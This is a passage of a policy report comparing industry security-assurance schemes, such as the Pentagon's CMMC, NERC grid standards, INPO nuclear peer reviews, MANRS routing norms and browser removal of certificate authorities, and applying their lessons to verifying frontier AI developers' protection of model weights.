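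Estimates of the cost differ widely. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* (2026) gives a cost of $104,670 to $117,768 for each of the about 76,000 companies expected to need an outside assessment. Assessing them all once would cost $8 billion to $9 billion. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that speaks for small companies, put the cost at up to about $593,800 per small firm, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2026). The higher estimate probably includes the cost of implementing the controls, which contractors had already agreed to do. Even the lower estimate would take about a tenth of the revenue from a $1 million contract.

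There were also too few assessors. SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* reports that the Small Business Administration counted roughly 100 approved assessment firms for more than 120,000 small businesses. By Pillsbury's lower count of companies, each firm would have to complete about 250 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day, to reach them all within three years. Hurried assessments would be less likely to find gaps, and companies still waiting for one could lose contracts even if their security was good.

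*EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) explains that universities that do military research asked for more flexible requirements. Davies also wanted the program to rely less on assessments that describe security on a single day, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The payment card figures support her on that point, since most companies that had passed an assessment were missing at least one control several months later.

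The department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half supported the pause. The majority was smaller than one might expect from companies that would have had to pay for the assessments. Some had probably paid already and did not want to lose their advantage over competitors that had waited.

The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the department that self-attestation among defence contractors was "a failed methodology". It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the 2019 audit and the MORSECORP case suggest the same conclusion. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on surveys published in August 2026 by two companies that sell security products and services to contractors. The surveys found that contractors' confidence in their compliance had risen faster than their ability to prove it.

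Much of the difficulty comes from the number of suppliers. A hundred assessment firms could not assess 76,000 companies quickly, but they could easily assess a dozen frontier developers. Those developers could easily afford $118,000, though checking one of them would cost more than that and require rarer skills, particularly at the higher security levels. The objection that the scheme would drive out small suppliers would apply mainly to the developers' own contractors, if the scheme covered them.

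### The software attestation form

The federal government also tried self-attestation for the software it buys. In March 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a form on which a software company's chief executive, or someone acting for them, had to declare that the company followed certain secure development practices. These included protecting the systems used to build its software and checking the software for flaws. A company could submit an outside assessment instead.

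In January 2025 President Biden ordered suppliers to send evidence with their forms and told CISA to check a sample. President Trump cancelled those plans in June. In January 2026 the White House budget office stopped requiring agencies to collect the forms, although any agency can still ask for one.

The budget office called the process unproven and burdensome. It argued that the forms had put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own risks, and did not address insecure hardware. It did not cite false attestations as a reason, and without the planned checks the government had no systematic way to find out how many attestations were false.

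## Electric grid and nuclear plant operators: industry bodies backed by regulators

North American electric utilities relied on voluntary rules for almost four decades. After a blackout in 2003 cut power to 50 million people, the US Congress gave the utilities' industry body the power to penalise companies that broke the rules. American nuclear plant operators set up their own industry body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It can't fine anyone, but it inspects every plant and tells all the chief executives how each plant did. Each body works alongside a federal regulator with legal powers, so it is hard to say how much either achieves by itself.

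### From peer pressure to law

Neighbouring utilities connect their power lines, so a failure at one can overload the next. In November 1965 a chain of such failures left 30 million people in eight northeastern states and Ontario without power for up to 13 hours, according to POWER's *Mandatory reliability rules are coming*. In 1968 the utilities set up a council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write common operating rules.

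NERC could not punish a utility that ignored the rules. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) says that compliance relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Both authors are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which now oversees NERC.

That arrangement came under strain in the 1990s, when utilities began to compete. A utility that paid for spare capacity or extra maintenance bore the whole cost, while its rivals shared the benefit of a steadier grid. Airlines had much the same incentive to skimp on screening baggage. In 1997 an industry panel and a government task force both concluded that the rules had to become mandatory. NERC and most of the industry agreed on the wording of a law in 1999, but Congress passed none of the bills that contained it.

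On 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines belonging to the Ohio utility FirstEnergy sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall. Its alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the problem was. The failures spread across eight states and parts of Canada and caused about $10 billion in losses. NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said in ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* (2003) that "either somebody broke the rules or we don't have the right rules in place." US and Canadian investigators found that utilities had broken NERC's rules and that this had contributed directly to the blackout.

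Congress then adopted the industry's wording almost unchanged in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC had already turned its policies into 90 measurable standards, which took effect in April 2005 while compliance was still voluntary, according to NERC's timeline. FERC certified NERC as the official standards body in 2006 and approved a first set of 83 mandatory standards in 2007. Mandatory cybersecurity standards, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, followed in 2008.

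Under the act, NERC drafts standards with the utilities, and FERC decides whether to approve them. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject. NERC can impose a penalty, which takes effect after 30 days unless FERC or the utility seeks a review. FERC originally capped penalties at $1 million per violation per day, and the cap has risen with inflation. SWIFT, by contrast, can only report a non-compliant bank to its supervisor, which decides whether to act.

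### How NERC checks compliance

NERC delegates most of the checking to regional bodies. The one covering the western grid, WECC, oversaw 492 organisations in the United States in May 2026, according to WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026). A regional body has four main ways to find out whether a utility complies:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Self-certification | The regional body asks the utility to declare whether it meets particular standards |
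| Self-report | The utility finds a violation and reports it without waiting for anyone to ask |
| Spot check | The regional body asks for evidence on a few standards, often at short notice |
| Audit | A team from the regional body examines records, interviews staff and may visit the site |

The organisations that run the grid from minute to minute must be audited at least every three years. Other utilities are audited less regularly, depending on how much harm their failure could do. The auditors work for the regional body, so a utility, unlike a bank or shop, can't choose a more lenient firm. FERC also audits a few utilities itself. In the year to September 2025, it found that most of their cybersecurity processes met the standards but some possible violations remained, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*.

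At first NERC and the regional bodies documented every violation in full, however small. Utilities reported more than 1,200 in 2008, and a backlog built up. In October 2009 NERC asked FERC to approve 564 penalties at once for older, mostly minor violations. Of those, 541 were for zero dollars and the other 23 totaled $91,000. NERC has since switched to recording low-risk violations as brief spreadsheet entries. Utilities must fix these violations but usually pay no penalty.

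First and Faugust describe FERC as willing to accept less paperwork but not less oversight. FERC lets some utilities log minor violations themselves instead of reporting each one separately, but only after a regional body has reviewed their internal controls. In 2022 it refused to let NERC stop passing on the logged violations, because it wanted to see all of them. It also rejected a proposal to drop the minimum audit frequency for the most important grid operators.

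Most violations are of cybersecurity standards. Five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 cases in 2025, while the most frequently broken operations and planning standard accounted for 89, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). WECC says that cybersecurity self-reports in its region rose 50% in four years, with a notable increase in late software updates and lapses in physical security. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that security got worse, because utilities with better internal checks find more violations and new versions of the standards create new ways to break them.

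### What an audit adds to self-reporting

Self-reporting can depend heavily on the prospect of an audit. An unnamed utility reported ten violations itself, but only three of them before the regional body told it that an audit was coming. It found the violations while preparing for that audit, according to NERC's *Notice of Penalty* (2019).

In the worst violation, the utility failed to check for new security updates every 35 days, as the standard required, or to install them on time. It also failed to record logins on 17 workstations and to cut off a departing employee's access to sensitive information by the end of the next day. The regional body treated earlier violations of the same kind as an aggravating factor. It gave the utility credit for the three early reports but not for the other seven, and set the penalty at $301,000.

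The largest known penalty at the time was $10 million, for 127 violations at a group of companies that NERC did not name. *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) cited industry sources who identified the group as Duke Energy, which served more than seven million electricity customers. The violations occurred over four years and included missing software updates and poor handling of laptops that employees connected to critical networks. None caused a power cut. NERC blamed a lack of "management engagement, support, and accountability", and the companies promised to set up a central compliance department and involve senior managers more closely.

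Most of the 127 violations were self-reported, but more than a dozen were found only through audits, according to E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine*. A scheme that relied on self-reports would therefore have missed at least a tenth of the known violations. It could easily have missed more, because the utility knew that auditors would visit, which gave it a reason to report violations first.

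The $10 million fine was more than triple the previous record for security violations, but it was small for Duke, which had revenue of roughly $24 billion in 2018, or more than $10 million every four hours. It was also far below the legal maximum. NERC could have sought $127 million under the original cap even if each violation had lasted only one day. A company that weighed only the fine against the cost of compliance might well have chosen the fine. The required overhaul, the executives' time and the risk of bad publicity probably mattered more than the fine.

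### The gaps the auditors could not find

An audit checks whether a utility meets the CIP standards, but the standards themselves may have gaps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, compared them with a widely used cybersecurity framework from NIST. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019) gives results for 12 categories covering how an organisation identifies its risks and protects its systems. The standards fully addressed one category, on access control, substantially addressed two and partially addressed seven. They did not address the other two, which concerned the organisation's business environment and its strategy for managing risk.

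A missing category doesn't always leave a weakness an attacker could use. NIST's framework is broad voluntary guidance, and some of it is hard to turn into rules an auditor can test. GAO's other finding was more serious. Only the larger or more critical parts of the grid had to meet the full set of standards, and FERC had approved that threshold without analyzing what would happen if someone attacked several smaller sites at once.

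Federal Times' *Is there a plan to protect the electric grid from cyberattacks* (2019) reports that the analysis did not consider a coordinated attack on parts of the grid generating less than 1,500 megawatts. Disabling two 1,000-megawatt power stations, each below that figure, would remove more power from the grid than disabling one 1,500-megawatt station.

FERC agreed with GAO and asked for public comments in June 2020. A NERC team recommended extra controls for smaller sites in October 2022, and NERC submitted a new standard in December 2024. FERC proposed a rule on it in September 2025, according to the Federal Register (2026), and approved it in March 2026. Smaller sites will have to verify the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications. The approval came six and a half years after GAO's report, and utilities then get time to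 comply.

Part of the delay arises because utilities help write rules that could later cost them money. NERC has acknowledged that utilities' wish to limit the risk of penalties sometimes stalls new standards. Since 2023, NERC's board has been able to order a standard in extraordinary circumstances if the usual process fails to produce one. NERC also plans a grace period after some new standards take effect, so utilities can report difficulties without fear of a penalty.

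Nobody has measured how much the CIP standards reduced successful attacks. GAO noted that cyber incidents had reportedly never caused a power cut in the United States, although attackers had disrupted grids abroad. This record is weak evidence that the standards work, because such attacks have been rare everywhere.

### Whether to name the violators

For years NERC published its cybersecurity penalties with the utility's name and technical details blacked out. It argued that an attacker could use the name to pick a target. FERC had taken the same position when it wrote the original rules, warning that naming a utility with a vulnerable system would let attackers "focus on a particular entity".

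The argument is strongest while a utility still has flaws to fix. But in the $301,000 case, the regional body had verified all the repairs by September 2018, seven months before NERC published the notice without naming the utility. By then, an attacker who saw the name would have learned only that the utility had once been careless. That could still help the attacker, since a company with ten known violations may have others, but much less than a list of unfixed flaws would.

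Secrecy also keeps customers and shareholders from pressing a fined company to improve, and keeps outsiders from judging whether the regulator treats large utilities leniently. Sobczak and Behr say that their publication decided to name Duke because industry sources credited the company with strengthening its security. They also identified Pacific Gas & Electric as the company that had paid the previous record fine, $2.7 million, after leaving sensitive grid information open to the internet for ten weeks. A well-meaning hacker had alerted the company to the exposure.

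People began using freedom-of-information requests to get violators' names, and FERC released a few. In August 2019 the staff of FERC and NERC proposed publishing each violator's name, the standards it had broken and the size of its penalty, while keeping the technical details secret. After the industry objected, the staff recommended in 2020 that nothing about individual cases be published, not even the redacted notices.

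The new policy, which FERC staff could adopt immediately, settled the dispute in favour of secrecy. The public now gets overall figures, such as the number of violations of each standard, but no account of what went wrong at a particular utility. FERC has repeatedly refused to let NERC stop publishing violations unrelated to security, even minor ones.

The 2019 proposal would probably have been a better compromise if NERC had published each name only after confirming the repairs. Another option is to share the information only with people who can act on it, as the nuclear industry's scheme does.

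### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. A valve had stuck in much the same way 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had made the same mistake without serious consequences, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

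The accident released little radiation, but it damaged every company with a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year, and public opposition grew. A presidential commission told the industry to set its own standards of excellence and independently check that companies met them. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company running a commercial reactor in the United States joined.

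Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because each company's future depended on the worst operator among them. The companies also depend on each other financially, because federal law requires the owners of every other reactor to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution is more than $100 million per reactor.

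About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for two weeks. Some are INPO employees, and others are engineers and managers on loan from other utilities. They watch the staff at work, interview them and look for weaknesses in areas such as maintenance and training. Because the people on loan run reactors themselves, they can spot bad habits that a checklist would miss, and they take good ideas back to their own plants.

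INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but once a year it gathers the chief executives and tells them how every plant did. An executive whose plant rated poorly has to face peers who know that an accident there could cost them billions.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets their premiums. Since the NRC requires plants to carry more than $1 billion of property insurance, a company would find it very difficult to leave INPO and keep operating.

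This is much stronger than the counterparty visibility in SWIFT's scheme, because the nuclear executives see a judgement by outside experts and none of them can opt out.

INPO also shares its reports with the NRC on the understanding that the NRC won't publish them. Public Citizen's nuclear campaign sued to get some of them and lost in 1992. The appeals court held that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had supplied voluntarily and would not normally make public. INPO had argued that plant staff would be less candid if their comments could appear in a newspaper.

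That kind of secrecy works best among companies that have little to hide from one another. Most utilities in 1979 had a regional monopoly, so they did not compete for customers. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, but recognised that oil companies would be more worried about revealing proprietary technology. Frontier AI developers are also direct rivals, and an engineer on loan from one would learn a great deal from two weeks inside another.

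### INPO's effect and the regulator's

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 because something had gone wrong, but less than once a year by the late 1990s. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by 2002. Rees gave INPO much of the credit for the early improvement.

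After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered plants to improve their control rooms, emergency plans and operator training. It stationed inspectors permanently at the plants and began grading each plant's performance. These changes applied to the same reactors over the same years as INPO's reviews, so comparing plants can't separate the effects of the two.

Commercial pressure also contributed in the later years. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that reactors improved their operating performance by about 10% when states opened electricity markets to competition and companies that already owned several plants bought more of them. Output is an imperfect measure of safety, because a company can raise it by postponing a necessary shutdown.

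The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the clearest example of the two bodies acting separately. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and it ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's chairman and president left in early 1988. INPO's pressure was far more effective once the NRC had closed the plant. Rees likewise concluded that INPO's influence depended on companies' fear of the regulator. One plant can't show how often that was true, and cases in which a private warning from INPO was enough would rarely have become public.

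A better test would check whether each plant's INPO rating predicts its later accidents and near misses, after controlling for the NRC's own grades. If it does, INPO's reviewers are finding problems that the NRC misses. INPO or the insurer could run this test, but outsiders can't because the ratings are secret.

Both bodies missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had developed for years while INPO teams visited repeatedly and NRC inspectors were based at the plant. The NRC had wanted the lid inspected by the end of 2001 but agreed to a delay of several weeks after the plant's operator, a FirstEnergy subsidiary, gave it misleading information about earlier inspections. In 2006 the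 subsidiary admitted that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC and agreed to pay $28 million.

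## Internet routing and web certificates: members that outsiders can check

Two schemes that protect the internet depend less on site visits than power-station inspections do, because anyone can see part of what their members do. MANRS, a routing-security programme, requires networks to announce only the internet addresses they have a right to announce, and researchers can compare the announcements with public records. Browser makers set rules for certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, and anyone can find many of the authorities' mistakes in public logs. Browser makers have used this kind of evidence to remove two large authorities. A network removed from MANRS loses little besides the use of the programme's logo.

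### How one network can announce another's addresses

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, run by internet providers, companies and universities. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. The Border Gateway Protocol, which carries these announcements, has no way to check whether they are true.

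Suppose Harbour Bank's internet provider announces the block of addresses that the bank's website uses. If another network announces the same block, some of the bank's customers will reach that network instead. The cause may be a typing error, which makes the website unreachable for those customers, or a hijack by someone who wants to intercept the traffic. Du, Testart and colleagues (2022), in *Mind Your MANRS*, note that hijackers have disrupted popular services, supported spam campaigns and caused large financial losses.

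A network can limit the damage by filtering, which means checking announcements against public databases of who may announce which addresses and dropping the false ones. The older databases, Internet Routing Registries, contain many inaccurate entries. A newer system, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), lets the holder of an address block publish a cryptographically signed record of who may announce it. But a hijack usually harms a provider's customers more than the provider itself, so providers have a weak incentive to pay for filtering.

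### What MANRS requires

A group of network owners launched the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) in 2014. MANRS's *Network Operator Actions* (2021) lists three compulsory actions for ordinary networks:

- **Filtering:** stop false announcements by the network itself or its customers.
- **Contact details:** keep them up to date so that other networks can get help quickly.
- **Registration:** record at least 90% of the address blocks the network announces in a public database.

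MANRS also recommends that these networks stop traffic with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to flood websites. A separate programme for cloud and content companies makes this compulsory and requires them to register every address block.

A network applying to join must have registered all its address blocks and gone three months without a false announcement. MANRS can suspend a member whose registrations stay below 90% for three months, and remove one that hasn't fixed its problems within six months. A removed member must stop using the logo and can't reapply for a year. The rules don't call for other members to stop exchanging traffic with it.

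### What the 2022 study found

Public collectors around the world record the routing announcements that reach them, so Du and colleagues could test the members listed on 1 May 2022 without their cooperation. They looked up each announcement in the databases and calculated what share of each member's own address blocks had correct records. To test filtering, they counted the false or wrongly registered announcements that each member had passed on from its direct customers.

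In the main programme, 810 of 849 member networks (95%) met the registration requirement. That includes 95 that passed automatically because they announced no addresses, but leaving them out barely changes the percentage. In the cloud and content programme, 18 of 21 networks complied, and the other three had registered more than 98% of their blocks.

The filtering results depend more on which members are counted. Du and colleagues reported that 83% of members fully met the requirement, but almost half of all members had no customer announcements to pass on.

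| Size of member | Members | Passed on no bad announcements | Same, counting only members that passed on any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 2 customer networks) | 451 | 448 (99%) | 101 of 104 (97%) |
| Medium (3 to 180) | 319 | 212 (66%) | 200 of 307 (65%) |
| Large (more than 180) | 24 | 0 | 0 of 24 |
| All | 794 | 660 (83%) | 301 of 435 (69%) |

Large members filter better than their result suggests. MANRS sets no threshold for filtering, so the researchers counted a member as failing if it passed on even one bad announcement. At the median large member, only 2.5% of customer announcements were bad. Still, *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* (2023) concludes that protection against hijacks depends mainly on large providers, because their filtering keeps a false announcement from spreading.

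Outside measurement can also make members look better than they are. If another network drops a false announcement before it reaches a member, the member appears to have blocked it. Organisations also choose which of their networks to enrol, and about 30% had left at least one out. Eight organisations announced addresses only from networks they had not enrolled, so MANRS's rules applied to none of their announcements.

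The researchers repeated the registration test on 12 weekly snapshots between February and May 2022, and 35 networks in the main programme failed every time. That was roughly long enough for MANRS to suspend them, but Du and colleagues found that MANRS was not enforcing its requirements. The Internet Society, the non-profit organisation that then hosted MANRS, sent members private monthly reports and declined to publicly name those that fell short.

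The researchers contacted six organisations with faulty registrations. Five replied, and two of those corrected the errors. Staff at two of the five did not know the monthly reports existed. In a September presentation, Gallo (2022) said that MANRS was now publishing a monthly score for each participant.

### Whether MANRS changed its members' behaviour

Members did better than non-members on registration. Among small networks, 61% of members had valid RPKI records for all their blocks, compared with 25% of non-members. Overall, RPKI records covered 58% of members' address space and 30% of non-members'.

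The difference in filtering was less consistent. Members were more likely than non-members to carry 34% of announcements with valid RPKI records but only 14% of those with invalid ones, which suggests that members as a group filtered better. This advantage came mainly from the large members. Among medium-sized networks, 91% of members and 92% of non-members passed on no RPKI-invalid announcements.

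None of this shows that MANRS caused the difference. Applicants must already meet the registration rule, so members would look better than non-members on the day they joined even if the programme had no effect. Some networks may have improved their records to join, which would be a benefit, but others were probably careful anyway. The share of members' address space with RPKI records rose sharply after 2020, when MANRS opened its programme for cloud and content companies and large firms such as Amazon and Cloudflare took part.

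Du and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found no evidence that MANRS members were more likely than other networks to block traffic with forged sender addresses. If MANRS had merely attracted careful networks, they would probably have done better on this too. Perhaps members follow MANRS's requirements but neglect its recommendations, including this one. But blocking forged addresses mostly benefits other networks, so even a careful company might not bother. *Martians Among Us* (2025) found 6,922 networks in 2023 that carried traffic with addresses that should never appear on the public internet. MANRS members accounted for 359 of them, including 124 known not to follow the anti-forgery recommendation.

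A better test would compare each network's record before and after it joined with the records of similar networks that never joined. The Internet Society gave the researchers the joining dates, so someone could run this test. Du and colleagues planned a simpler comparison of routing incidents before and after MANRS began.

Later measurements show some improvement. *Studying Conformance of MANRS Members* (Du, 2023) found that 85% of members met both the filtering and registration requirements in November 2022. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) sent test traffic to address blocks with invalid announcements and measured how often it headed for a network the records did not authorise. That share fell from 17.9% to 14.0% over the study. The study covers both members and non-members, so the fall is only weak evidence about MANRS.

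The same study shows how quickly outsiders can spot a change at one company. Angola Cables, which carries traffic for other networks, apparently tightened its filtering in late April. The researchers were tracking blocks through it, and the share with misdirected test traffic fell from 45% to 20% the next day and to 5% a week later.

### How browser makers choose certificate authorities

A customer whose traffic goes to the wrong computer still has some protection. Before showing Harbour Bank's website, the browser checks its certificate, a signed digital document confirming that the site belongs to the bank's domain name. A certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Any authority can issue a certificate for almost any website, so a careless authority endangers websites that have never done business with it.

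Each major browser maker decides which certificate authorities its browser will accept. If a certificate comes from any other authority, the browser warns the visitor. Google requires that an authority's value to Chrome users exceed the risk of accepting it. Authorities must also follow the Baseline Requirements, common rules written by the CA/Browser Forum, whose members include both authorities and browser makers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, requires authorities to report every breach of the rules publicly, as webpki explains in *Entrust mis-issues a certificate, Refuses To Follow CA/B Rules*.

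Certificate authorities hire outside auditors each year, who often use a standard called WebTrust. The auditors examine what other outsiders can't see, such as physical security, staff background checks, who can issue certificates and whether anyone reviews the system logs.

Certificate Transparency lets outsiders check the certificates that authorities issue. Authorities submit certificates to public logs, which anyone can search and which are designed so that entries can't be deleted. If Harbour Bank finds a certificate for its domain that it never requested, it knows something has gone wrong. An outsider can't tell from the log alone whether the bank requested the certificate.

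### Symantec

In September 2015 Google learned of a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued it as an internal test. The certificate appeared in the public logs, according to SecurityWeek. Symantec's first investigation found 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work", according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015). Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for real domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

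On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, reported that he had searched the logs for words such as "test" and found about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities. According to *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017), Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a Korean company that could issue certificates on its behalf. Symantec's software had flagged the problems, but CrossCert's managers overrode the warnings, and Symantec had no process for reviewing overrides.

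Symantec had relied on audits to supervise CrossCert and three similar partners. CrossCert's auditor, Ernst & Young's Korean firm, had given it a clean report for the year to June 2016. All 127 certificates dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016, so that audit could not have caught them. CrossCert had also narrowed the audit's scope to save money, and the auditor's report did not mention this. At another partner, auditors had found untrained staff issuing certificates and a badly insecure network. Symantec made that partner fix those problems but did not check the certificates the partner had already issued, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*.

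The audits of Symantec itself had been more useful. In 2015 they reported that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that staff had failed to review system logs. Searching the public certificate logs would not have revealed either problem. Mozilla received the reports and raised no objection at the time.

Google said the number of affected certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. The larger figure probably covers every certificate the four partners had issued, because Symantec's totals for CrossCert and the other three add up to about that many. Mozilla listed only 127 as confirmed cases. Many of the rest may have been accurate, but Symantec could not show that its partners had checked them all properly.

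Symantec was too large to remove overnight. In January 2015 it had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates, although its share fell afterwards. Google worried that people would start ignoring browser warnings if they saw too many, so in March 2017 it proposed reducing the maximum age of Symantec certificates in stages. Website owners complained that the timetable was confusing and would punish them for Symantec's failures. One said that Google's earlier removal of a cheap authority, StartCom, had disabled his website and left him only with authorities that charged at least ten times as much.

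Google announced its final dates in July 2017, in a message reproduced in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017). From April 2018, Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and from October 2018 it would reject all remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems. This gave website owners almost nine months to replace the older certificates and 15 months to replace the rest. Google avoided dates around the new year, when many companies freeze changes to their computer systems. Companies could keep accepting the old certificates in their own copies of Chrome until January 2019 (Google, 2018).

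Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert. Symantec's customers could get replacement certificates from DigiCert or any other accepted authority, but anyone who renewed through Symantec's old systems had to replace the certificate again before October 2018. *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) exempted a few authorities that operated under Symantec but had independent management and audits. These probably included Google's and Apple's, because by then only those two companies remained in Symantec's programme for customers that ran their own authorities.

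### Entrust

Entrust's failures were less alarming. In March 2024 Ryan Dickson told the company that some of its certificates lacked a required link to its published policies. About 26,668 had the fault, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*. The rules gave Entrust five days to revoke them. Instead it kept issuing faulty certificates, argued that the missing link did not affect security and proposed changing the rule. It gave way after public criticism, but by 1 May it had revoked only 55% of the faulty certificates.

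Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that the events had "no security implications", as quoted in Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. Mozilla agreed that the original incidents were relatively minor but said that Entrust's response had made them much more serious. Mozilla found Entrust's new commitments little different from its 2020 promise to revoke faulty certificates on time.

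An authority that can't replace harmless certificates within five days may not manage it when the certificates are dangerous, so even a fault as minor as a missing link may justify expelling a company. Outsiders have few other ways to judge how an authority would behave in an emergency. But the inference could be unfair to a company with sound internal security and poor administration.

On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, and it eventually set the cut-off at 11 November. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken commitments. Apple's cut-off followed on 15 November, DigiCert notes, and Mozilla's on 30 November. Chrome dates each certificate by a timestamp from the public logs, so an authority can't get around the cut-off by backdating.

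Entrust's customers had an easier time than Symantec's because their existing certificates worked until they expired. They had four and a half months' notice and then needed a different authority only for their next certificate. Entrust lost the power to issue certificates that the main browsers would accept, but it kept part of the business. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) reports that Entrust arranged to vet applicants for another authority, SSL.com, which would issue the certificates and be responsible for any mistakes.

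### Why a few browser makers could expel large members

A website needs a certificate that works in all the main browsers, so if one browser rejects a certificate authority's certificates, they can become almost unsellable. The browser maker can enforce its decision through a software update, without the authority's consent or a court order. Websites can also buy an equivalent certificate elsewhere, whereas a bank may have only one suitable partner in a particular country.

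Mozilla published its lists of each company's failures, and anyone could look up the certificates, which made the decisions easier to defend. This mattered because a browser maker that acts alone takes a commercial risk. If a website works in every browser but one, users tend to blame that browser. Google and Mozilla therefore negotiated the Symantec plan together, and Symantec took part in the discussions.

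Symantec still got more time because of its size. The arrangement also leaves a lot of power with a few companies that have their own interests.

MANRS also has good public evidence, but no comparable way to make exclusion damaging. The electricity regulators have little public evidence, but their auditors can demand records that the public never sees, and the law backs their penalties. Outside observation is therefore most valuable to an operator that has no legal right to inspect its members. An operator with neither outside observation nor that right has to rely on what members declare or on assessors the members choose, as SWIFT largely does.

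### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders have a chance to notice a false route or certificate, because it can harm people only if other computers receive it. The security of the systems that produce routes and certificates is much harder to observe. In 2015 Google asked for an outside audit of Symantec's claim that its testing tool had never exposed secret signing keys to employees, because the public logs could not show whether it was true. A prototype from the Dutch research group SIDN Labs for MANRS+, an extended version of MANRS, likewise measures only routing controls and leaves out those that need self-declaration or an audit. The scans of online shops also could not detect how a shop stored card data.

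Theft of model weights would be harder still to detect from outside, because a thief can run a copied model privately, while a forged certificate has to be shown to visitors' browsers. Outsiders can look for weaknesses in a developer's public website or find weights that someone has posted online, but they can't tell from a model's answers how many employees are able to copy its weights. Checking that would require access to the developer's own systems.

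## What frontier AI companies now promise and disclose about security

Outsiders can't inspect a frontier developer's systems, so they depend on what it publishes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published policies on severe risks. Protecting model weights is one of the elements these policies share. Such a policy is a little like a SWIFT attestation, except that each developer also writes its own controls, so two developers could both keep their promises even if one was far easier to steal from.

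### Anthropic's protections and the attackers they leave out

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It protects its most capable models with a set of measures called ASL-3. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of the security controls it planned, which Anthropic (2026) keeps online with the policy's history. They include:

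- giving employees only temporary access to weights, after they state a reason, confirm with a hardware device and get approval
- letting only approved software run on employees' computers
- planting fake model weights as bait for intruders
- searching offices for listening devices.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further push that began in April 2026, when the company decided its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic did not say how many accounts still had access, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the reduction made.

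In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of unknown software flaws "out of scope" for ASL-3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Those are largely the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to withstand.

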